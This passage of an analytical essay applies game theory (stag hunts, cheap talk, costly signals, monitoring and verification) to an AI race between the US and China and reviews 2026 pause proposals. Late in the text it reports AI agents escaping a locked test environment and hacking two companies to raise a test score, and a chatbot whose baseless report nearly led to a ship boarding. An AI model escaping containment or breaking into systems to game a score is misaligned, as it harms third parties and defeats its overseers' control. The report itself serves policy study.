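The middle column can't be avoided either. Any talk that produces some restraint must sometimes let committed racers exploit peaceful rivals, because otherwise the racers would never reveal themselves. Every type of government is still better off than if a race were certain. In a worse equilibrium with the same two messages, many more governments say hawk, and both sides show restraint only about half the time, even when committed racers are extremely rare. The two sides can also always ignore each other's messages.

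Baliga and Sjöström find all three kinds of speaker in history. Britain was a sincere dove in 1912, when Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany and was rebuffed. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he agreed to keep his fleet to 35% of Britain's. Ronald Reagan was the third kind, since he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These labels are easy to assign in hindsight, and real governments have no agreed code in which two hawkish speeches mean peace. The more useful lesson for AI is that a friendly statement does little to rule out the most dangerous kind of rival, because that rival would make it too.

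### Third parties who provoke

Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* adds a speaker outside government, an extremist in country A who can only make a public statement. Everyone knows that he wants A to race and B to hold back. Unlike B, he also knows A's cost of racing.

He has no reason to provoke B if A will race anyway, or if A is so mild that it will hold back whatever happens. In both cases he would only make B more aggressive. He speaks out only when A would otherwise hold back but can be frightened into racing. B understands this, so it takes a provocation as evidence that A is about to race. B then races unless its own cost is extremely high. A expects that and races too.

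Suppose *d* is 10, *μ* is 1 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 12. Without the extremist, both sides hold back 44% of the time. With him, the figures are these:

| | A races if its cost is below | B races if its cost is below | Chance that B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extremist | 4.0 | 4.0 | 33% |
| Extremist stays silent | 6.0 | 6.7 | 56% |
| Extremist provokes | 8.5 | 10.0 | 83% |

Both sides now hold back only 13% of the time. Even his silence does harm, because B infers that A isn't one of the governments he could have swayed and is therefore more likely to be a determined racer. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue.

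The two governments might agree to ignore him, but Aumann's objection applies to that agreement as well, since each would urge calm on the other even if it meant to race. A leader who doesn't respond may also look weak at home. An extremist who wants peace can't undo the damage in a stag hunt. Everyone knows that he would call for calm in all circumstances, so they learn nothing when he does. (In a game of chicken the roles are reversed, and only the pacifist has any influence.)

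The paper doesn't discuss AI, but a company that sells AI to the military, a hawkish ministry or a congressional commission could play the extremist's role if it wanted its own government to race and knew how close the government was to doing so. The 2024 call for an AGI "Manhattan Project" took the form the model describes, although Beijing showed little sign of alarm. Someone who sincerely believes that the rival is already racing doesn't fit the model, since he might favour restraint if he learned otherwise, but Beijing would find it hard to tell such a person from an extremist.

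### Back channels and public pledges

A public statement can create common knowledge of restraint or of a failed attempt at it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, studies this in a stag hunt between two groups whose leaders change over time. Each leader has only an unreliable memory of one earlier encounter. An experienced leader may send a costly private reassurance to a new leader on the other side.

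Private reassurance makes conflicts less likely to start but doesn't shorten them. A conflict ends only when somebody mistakes an aggressive act for a peaceful one. If this happens in 10% of rounds, a conflict lasts ten rounds on average. If messages sometimes leak, their outcomes become public. With the same payoffs, a leaked success can lead to permanent peace and a leaked failure to permanent distrust. The paper therefore recommends public pledges where audiences can be relied on to build on a first success, and back channels elsewhere.

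The argument has a gap. In the main equilibrium, only leaders who remember a conflict send costly signals of reassurance, but by the paper's formula, leaders who remember peace would gain more from sending them. So the paper's advice is best taken as a plausible suggestion. The 2024 Geneva talks on AI do fit the pattern. They went badly, everyone knew it, and a two-year freeze followed, though a change of administration in Washington could also explain much of the freeze.

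Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also show that costless messages from one side alone convey no information in their model, because every sender prefers whichever message wins more cooperation. A government that wants to reassure its rival without waiting for a reply therefore has to send a costly signal.

### A step that a committed racer would not copy

Andrew Kydd, whose model of spirals appeared earlier, also developed the standard theory of costly reassurance. A side can prove its good intentions by taking a risk that a state willing to cooperate would accept but a state committed to racing would not. This is possible if trustworthy states will risk more for mutual restraint than untrustworthy ones.

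In the first stag hunt, *d* is 10, *c* is 4 and *μ* is 1. Suppose that fear is about to make both sides race, but A can first cancel a valuable project, a loss it will bear whatever happens next. If A is a willing partner and the step convinces B not to race, A gets 0 instead of −4, so it would accept a loss of up to 4. A committed racer will race in any case, so convincing B brings it only the advantage of racing alone, which is 1. Any step that loses A between 1 and 4 therefore distinguishes a willing partner from a committed racer.

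A must also consider that B may be a committed racer. If the chance of that is *p*, the cost of the step has to lie

above (1 − *p*)*μ* and below *c* − *pd*.

At a 20% chance, the range shrinks to between 0.8 and 2, and at 30% to between 0.7 and 1. It disappears at one in three, A's critical probability. Costly signals can therefore calm a rival that distrusts A, but they don't help A once A itself distrusts the rival too much.

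The most reassuring steps are those that would set back a government planning to race more than one planning to slow down. Giving up computing power is one example, since a government that plans to slow down has less use for it. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

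All this depends on the lone racer's prize being small. If a committed racer expected to gain 20 by racing alone, it would give up as much as 20 to be believed, far more than a willing partner could give up and still come out ahead. Many people expect advanced AI to offer a prize of that kind.

### Promising not to use decisive power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage over them. This is a different sense of "restraint" from the one in the stag-hunt model. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but they worry that a rival who expected one might attack first to prevent it. A believable promise would also help in a race, because the rival would have less to lose by falling behind.

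They sort costly signals by when the state pays.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems follow published rules |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Keeping that research going |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets left with a third party |

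Sunk costs and installment costs both fail here for the reason just given. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a war, and an aggressive American government would gain 50 by using its advantage against others. A restrained government would give up at most 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 60, because it would also keep its chance to gain the 50. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one.

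Tying hands can work in principle, because a government bears the penalty only if it breaks its word. In this example the penalty would have to be at least 50. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have no way to punish a state that dominates them.

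Reducible costs seem more promising to them because such costs put something tangible at stake. The United States could place computer chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI. A dominant state might also take its property back by force, though it would at least have to strike the host and the victim of its broken promise at the same time.

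A restrained government may also be replaced, or its members may change once they hold power. Suppose the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated. It would then attack rather than accept more than a 10% chance that a restrained America turns aggressive. A penalty large enough to restrain even an aggressive government would solve this problem, because America would stay restrained whoever was in office.

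For the near future, Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike and tighten the rules on reporting covert action. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill, for example, covered only combat expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might be over in hours. Some measures could also backfire, since new oversight rules for AI-derived weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

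None of these measures would reassure a rival that was certain America would become dominant and act aggressively. Patell and Guest's best argument is that no rival is certain of either. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America would get it first, and a 50% chance that America would then use it against China. Multiplied together, these give a 12.5% chance that all three happen, which is above the 10% that the rival in the last example would tolerate. If modest measures lowered only the last estimate, from 50% to 30%, the total would fall to 7.5%. That might be enough to prevent an attack, but it might not prevent a race, because a race takes less fear to start.

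### Signals that can be undone

Deleting a model can be easier to reverse than scrapping a missile, because the laboratory may have kept a copy, while the state has to build another missile. A laboratory can also resume a suspended training run from the last saved version. Rules written into a model can be undone too. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can cheaply remove its refusals. Even if the model could not be altered, it might help to build a successor without the rules, or a secret data centre might already be training one.

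The objection is strongest against signals meant to make aggression impossible, and weaker against Kydd's kind, which reveal what a government wants. A company that gives up six months of revenue by suspending a project doesn't get that money back when it resumes. But its rival has learned only what the company wanted during those six months, so the company would have to keep giving up revenue to stay believable.

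Chips and data centres are harder to copy than software, which is one reason to leave chips abroad instead of promising to delete a model. A commitment may not have to last forever. Patell and Guest point out that a rival who expects to catch up needs reassurance only until then. Even for that long, a promise about software would reassure the rival only if it had some way of knowing that no other copy was in use.

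## Monitoring, verification and conditional agreements

A government that doesn't believe its rival's promises may still hold back if it can check what the rival does and respond in time. An agreement that allows this changes what each side can expect from racing and from restraint, even if it doesn't improve anyone's intentions.

### How an agreement changes the payoffs

In the running example, racing costs 4 (*c*), holding back alone loses 10 (*d*), and racing alone brings an advantage of 1 (*μ*). A side races if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to race. An agreement can raise that critical probability in several ways:

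- It can cushion the side that falls behind, for instance with a guaranteed share of the benefits of AI. If this lowers *d* from 10 to 7, the critical probability rises to 50%.
- It can punish cheating. A penalty of 2 for racing alone lowers *μ* from 1 to −1, and the critical probability rises to 45%.
- It can make cheating visible. If each side has a 50% chance of catching the other in time to start racing again, half of all attempts to race alone end as ordinary mutual races. That lowers *d* to 7 and *μ* to 0.5, and the critical probability rises to 54%.

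Visibility affects both numbers at once, so it can make mutual restraint an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, in the earlier version of the game where racing alone was worth +2, a 50% chance of detection lowers that payoff to −1.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Critical probability, stag hunt | Critical probability, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | None (always race) |
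| 50% | 54% | 25% |
| 80% | 76% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that a side that catches a cheat can rejoin the race without having lost ground. (Faster news that a rival has stopped can sometimes do harm, as Fudenberg and Koh found, but this is news that a rival has started again.)

### Why time runs out during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that the time a country has to respond to cheating shrinks even while both countries comply with the agreement.

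In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes about 11% of the gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to draw level instead of six. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by

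(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. The multiplier is close to 1 for a follower that copies almost nothing, and 2 when *u* is about 3.9.

The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the pace of research every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause therefore needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. An observer comparing the two countries' models would see the same gap throughout.

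Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, a mutual race 1, racing alone without detection 3.2, and holding back alone 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and *w* the response window in months. Two bounds limit *m*:

- Deterrence sets the minimum. Monitoring exposes a cheat in time with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), and the cheat then gets 1 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops paying when that probability reaches 32%, so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.
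- Participation sets the maximum. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and each gains 1.5 by replacing a race with restraint, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of restraint after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
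| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of deterring the follower outweighs the benefit of restraint. If the leader needs two months to restart, this happens earlier, at month 10.9.

An agreement can also give countries time for safety research. If both countries commit to the same amount of this research and verify it, mutual restraint becomes safer and so more valuable, and Gan's example then supports an agreement through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends support through month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point because the example's 36-month pause is too close to its end for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart, not because cooperation collapses. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the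 first day.

Monitoring turns Gan's prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so the countries must trust each other enough to choose restraint. At the minimum *m*, a country that is certain its rival will comply does equally well by cheating or complying, so any doubt makes it race. With Gan's payoffs, raising *m* from 0.032 to 0.045 at the start of the pause would let each country tolerate a 48% chance that the other will race. By month 18, the most monitoring they would accept lets the follower tolerate only about an 8% chance, so the agreement is fragile well before month 18.9.

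None of these dates is a forecast. Gan had no evidence for choosing the values that countries place on survival and control, and took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Other inputs give very different answers. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. If a mutual race brought an 80% risk of catastrophe, as it does in the scenario, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible until six months of safety research had made racing less deadly. The shrinking window is a more reliable result than the dates, since it follows whenever computing power keeps growing during the pause. The window would shrink more slowly if the agreement also limited new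 chips.

### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying more on tracking chips than on hunting for secret data centres, because only a few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

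It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. One method Scher and Thiergart find promising is to limit the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. They could still answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of a data centre's declared work, but they would need a computer cluster that both sides trust with their secrets.

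*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds methods that rely on people and need little preparation. The table combines the two papers' assessments.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
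| Inspections of declared sites | How many chips a site has | Usable now, given access |
| Electricity records | That a site runs large computers | Usable now, but they can't single out AI training |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and false declarations | Nearly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Timing a chip's replies to distant servers | Roughly where the chip is | Needs engineering but no new science |
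| Counters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread |
| Cryptographic records of training | Which training runs took place | Needs research |

Laboratory results can overstate how ready a verification method is. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, but only when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

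Undeclared sites are the weakest point in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders can mostly find a data centre equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips if nobody hides it, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A 1,000-chip data centre has cooling like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a state tries to conceal its sites, inspectors can't rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Perhaps a million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips have no traceable owner. These estimates use public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

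The computing needed for a dangerous model is also falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, few enough to be hard to detect in overhead imagery. At the fastest rate, it would need fewer than 200 in one year. An agreement that lasts more than a few months may therefore have to restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including ways to look for covert projects.

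Barnett's most important point is that inspectors have a much better chance of preventing a dangerous model than of controlling one that already exists. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running it may take only a few, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Work on counters built into chips would have to begin more than five years before they are needed, even on Ansari's most optimistic figures.

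Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because giving inspectors access can often replace monitoring technology. A country that lets inspectors into its data centres has less need for chips that report their own activity, though it may have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

### When openness threatens security

Arms control has historically been rare, even though it would save both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because monitoring can reveal too much to a rival. They reject the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting its rival look. An agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side can use what it learns to attack or outbuild the other. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the two sides can't reach an agreement,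 however much they would gain from one.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had no such weapons left to hide but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it believed the United States would use those inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could count the ships from outside. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

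The running example illustrates this trade-off. Inspections that catch half of all cheats raise the critical probability from 33% to 54%. If the inspectors also learn secrets that raise the advantage of racing alone from 1 to 5, the critical probability falls back to 33%, cancelling the gain. If that advantage rises above 8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

AI looks hard to monitor without exposing secrets. A building that holds the chips inspectors want to count may also hold the weights of a company's best model, the methods used to train it, and perhaps military projects. A list of data centres could also help an adversary choose targets. The monitoring cost in Gan's model covers only resources, so a country worried about such leaks would accept less monitoring than the model implies, and the agreement would end sooner.

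To address this objection, Baker and colleagues propose devices, vetted by both sides, that would record traffic between chips and analyse it without revealing models or data to inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world without relying on any processor that both sides must trust. Such devices could greatly weaken the objection once they work, but most of the methods that are ready now are intrusive.

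Negotiators can also limit things that inspectors can check without seeing many secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, which requires visits to a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which could require searches of many military bases. For AI, the equivalent would be counting chips as they leave the factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, so this would expose little about American or Chinese laboratories. The count would miss chips already in use.

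A third reply is that countries have accepted intrusive checks before. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Coe and Vaynman's theory allows for this because it predicts inspections where the secrets at risk are minor. Their model also never requires perfect monitoring, and in Gan's example a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But this would do little to reassure a government that fears even one successful violation, since a cheat in Gan's example would still go undetected 68% of the time.

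### "We slow if you slow"

A conditional pledge is a promise to hold back if the rival does. Demis Hassabis said something similar at Davos, that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. The condition protects a side from holding back alone, but only if it can see whether the rival has slowed. It also leaves open who moves first. If both sides say "we slow if you slow" and then wait, they can continue racing without breaking their promises. A fixed date solves this, for example if each side promises to stop training larger models on 1 March unless the other has refused inspectors by then. With several companies, each can make its promise depend on all the others signing, so that if one refuses, the rest don't have to hold back while it continues.

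A committed racer would make the same pledge, so a refusal to accept inspectors would reveal more than the words do.

Small matched steps reduce what each side has to risk before it learns whether the other will hold back. Suppose two rivals divide the running example into ten equal steps, each with a tenth of the original payoffs, and each side can see what the other did before taking the next step. Considered alone, a small step has the same critical probability as the whole, one third. But the first step also shows each side how its rival behaves. If a rival that holds back once will keep doing so, and racing by either side makes both race from then on, a side should hold back in the first step unless it thinks the rival is more than 87% likely to race.

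A patient committed racer could cooperate for nine steps and cheat on the tenth. Its rival would then lose 1 instead of 10, which is the main advantage of moving in small steps. The scheme fails if a single step can decide the race, as the last one might if it concerned an AI system able to improve itself. Barnett suggests starting modestly, with governments telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. This would help them judge the danger and prepare for inspections, although Coe and Vaynman's warning applies to these disclosures too.

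### Paying the follower not to race

The leader can also make holding back more attractive to the follower. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a deal in which the follower does no research of its own and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both race.

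An agreement in which the leader shares knowledge with the laggard can hold where one based on cash payments would fail. If the leader pays cash, the gap between them grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

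Whether the deal works also depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind would rather try to win, and a leader three or more ahead would rather keep its discoveries. For some payoffs, the deal works even when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a historical example of a conditional agreement. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that would have given the superpowers a permanent privilege, and they obtained a promise of civilian nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. It is uncertain how much of this the bargain explains, because some studies find that countries receiving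 civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

For AI, the bargain has two drawbacks. The leader keeps developing AI, so the world still depends on the leader being careful. Sharing discoveries also speeds up diffusion, which in Gan's model gives the leader less time to respond if the follower cheats. A leader could avoid the second problem by sharing medicines, access to finished systems or safety research instead of methods for building stronger models. These would still lower *d*, the follower's loss from holding back, but they would be easier to withdraw, so the follower would be less sure that the leader would keep supplying them.

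### Which measures need trust first

| Measure | What a side must already believe | Can it build trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside, by satellite or through trade records | Nothing about the rival | A little, by ruling out very large secret projects |
| Conditional pledge | That it can see whether the rival complies | Only when somebody acts on it |
| Small matched steps | That there is some chance the rival will reciprocate | Yes, with each step |
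| Continuing exchange of discoveries | That either side could return to the race if the other cheats | Yes, for as long as it continues |
| Single large payment | That the recipient will keep its word afterwards | Hardly, since the recipient can take the money and race |
| Inspectors inside sensitive sites | That the rival won't exploit what they see | Yes, probably more than anything else here |

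Two governments that distrust each other would do best to start with outside monitoring and small steps, and leave inspections of sensitive sites until later. Domestic upheaval needn't prevent this. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible.

A gradual approach takes time, and delay makes the later steps harder. If algorithms improve at even the slowest rate that Barnett cites, the amount of computing that inspectors have to look for would shrink by a factor of 27 during three years of confidence-building. Governments could shorten the delay by developing and testing the monitoring devices before they agree on what to limit, because that work doesn't require either side to slow down.

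## The 2026 proposals to slow AI, and the replies from Washington and Beijing

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. Their remarks fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, since each might still have hoped to cheat while the others paused. To rule out a prisoner's dilemma, they would have had to add that they would hold back even if they could race ahead unnoticed. More detailed proposals in the second half of the year drew replies from the US and Chinese governments, so those months offer a rough test of the stag-hunt model.

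### A petition from inside the companies

In June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

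The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety among the best-known signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, and Sam Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, in case AI that speeds up its own development outran people's ability to control it. They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Their letter named no limit, unlike the open letter of March 2023, whose proposed limit no leading laboratory adopted. But the signatories worked for the companies that would have to keep to any limit.

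After 28 July, each laboratory knew that senior people at the others had publicly accepted the danger and the idea of joint limits. But the signatories also wrote that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone, so it was also public that nobody meant to go first. Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down, while a laboratory that slows alone risks defeat. That is also true of a stag hunt. The two games differ in what a laboratory would gain by racing while the others held back, which Axios doesn't discuss.

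Meta's position was unclear. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean abandoning American values. A single company whose restraint is in doubt can keep the rest racing. If a laboratory thinks two of its competitors are each 5% likely to race and a third is 30% likely, the chance that at least one races is about 37%, just above the one-in-three threshold in the first stag hunt example.

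### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the company heads who had signed could just stop. Other critics suspected that the largest laboratories wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The economist Christian Catalini, whose model of rivalry between countries appeared earlier, asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves.

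Sinofsky's objection is weaker than it sounds, because in a stag hunt even a company that sincerely wants restraint loses by holding back alone. But signing isn't evidence of sincerity either, because a company that meant to race would gladly sign if that made its competitors slow down, as Aumann's argument about cheap talk implies. OpenAI did briefly pause its own model training, which Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to do. The pause shows that a company will hold back alone when it is frightened enough of its own systems, but it reveals little about what OpenAI expected its rivals to do.

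Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made Sinofsky's argument on behalf of the government. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. The signatories had turned to Washington because no company can bind its competitors. After Bessent's answer, each company could still only slow down alone or not slow down at all.

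### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those in the OpenAI incident could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
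- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this raises legal difficulties and needs government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not as halting training. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. This is a claim about payoffs, because in the earlier shared-catastrophe example the game was a stag hunt only if restraint cut the risk by more than 20 percentage points. A pause that researchers can't use would cut it by very little.

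The first step comes closest to a costly signal. Having outside evaluators on site would inconvenience any company, but much more so one planning a secret sprint. They would also shorten the detection lag. But Anthropic promised access, not a slower pace, so a competitor could fully believe the promise and still expect Anthropic to race. Evaluators chosen by an American company would reassure Beijing even less.

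Amodei also wrote that pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead in AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

### Why Beijing could read the plan as an attempt to win

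Two days later, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published the commerce ministry's reply. According to Stan, the ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while asking for measures to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

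As Stan notes, the ministry treated one executive's essay as White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, offered a reason for this, arguing that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

The stag-hunt model supports part of Xiang's complaint. The first payoff table put mutual restraint at 0 for both sides, which assumes neither is worse off for agreeing. If both countries slow down while America withholds chips, China may stay behind for as long as the agreement lasts. The next table changes only China's payoff from mutual restraint.

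| China's payoff from mutual restraint | Chance of an American race above which China races | Game for China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | Stag hunt |
| −1 | 25% | Stag hunt |
| −2 | 14% | Stag hunt |
| −3.5 | None (always race) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| −5 | None (always race) | Deadlock |

At −2, China would race even if it thought America 80% likely to keep its word. Below −3, it would race even if it were certain America would. But the controls also raise China's cost of racing, which gives it less reason to race. If that cost rises from 4 to 5, the critical probability at −2 rises from 14% to 29%, slightly below the original 33%.

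The offer may also affect what Beijing believes about American aims, because an America determined to win would want China to lose its chips as well as slow down. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 30% chance that America is committed to racing. It thinks a committed racer would attach chip controls to an offer of restraint 90% of the time, and a sincere partner would do so half the time. On seeing the controls, Beijing should raise its estimate to 44%, which is enough to make it race even with the original payoffs.

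But a sincere partner might want the controls just as much. In Gan's model of a pause, the leader has less time to respond to cheating as the follower installs more chips, so an American who wanted to slow down but feared being overtaken would have good reason to ask for controls. If Beijing thought sincere partners and committed racers were equally likely to ask, the request would not help it tell them apart. Anthropic had also called for tighter controls in 2025, so this part of the essay contained little new information.

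The plan's terms, then, are probably a worse problem than the signal. As Stan quotes the plan, the controls apply whether or not China slows down. Amodei could have offered to relax them as China admitted inspectors, which would have made restraint worth more to Beijing and given it a reason to comply.

### A dialogue and a hotline

President Trump, who had the power to offer terms, did not want to slow down. He had called beating China the main thing that mattered in the AI race (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When he received Xi at the White House in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

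The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said a first dialogue had already taken place as part of that month's trade talks. The next was due in November.

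A near-accident may have helped bring about the agreement on the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship during the war with Iran. The chatbot produced a baseless report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst caught the error. CNN published the story two days before the trade talks at which officials agreed on the channel. Neither government has linked the two events, so their timing is the only evidence of a connection.

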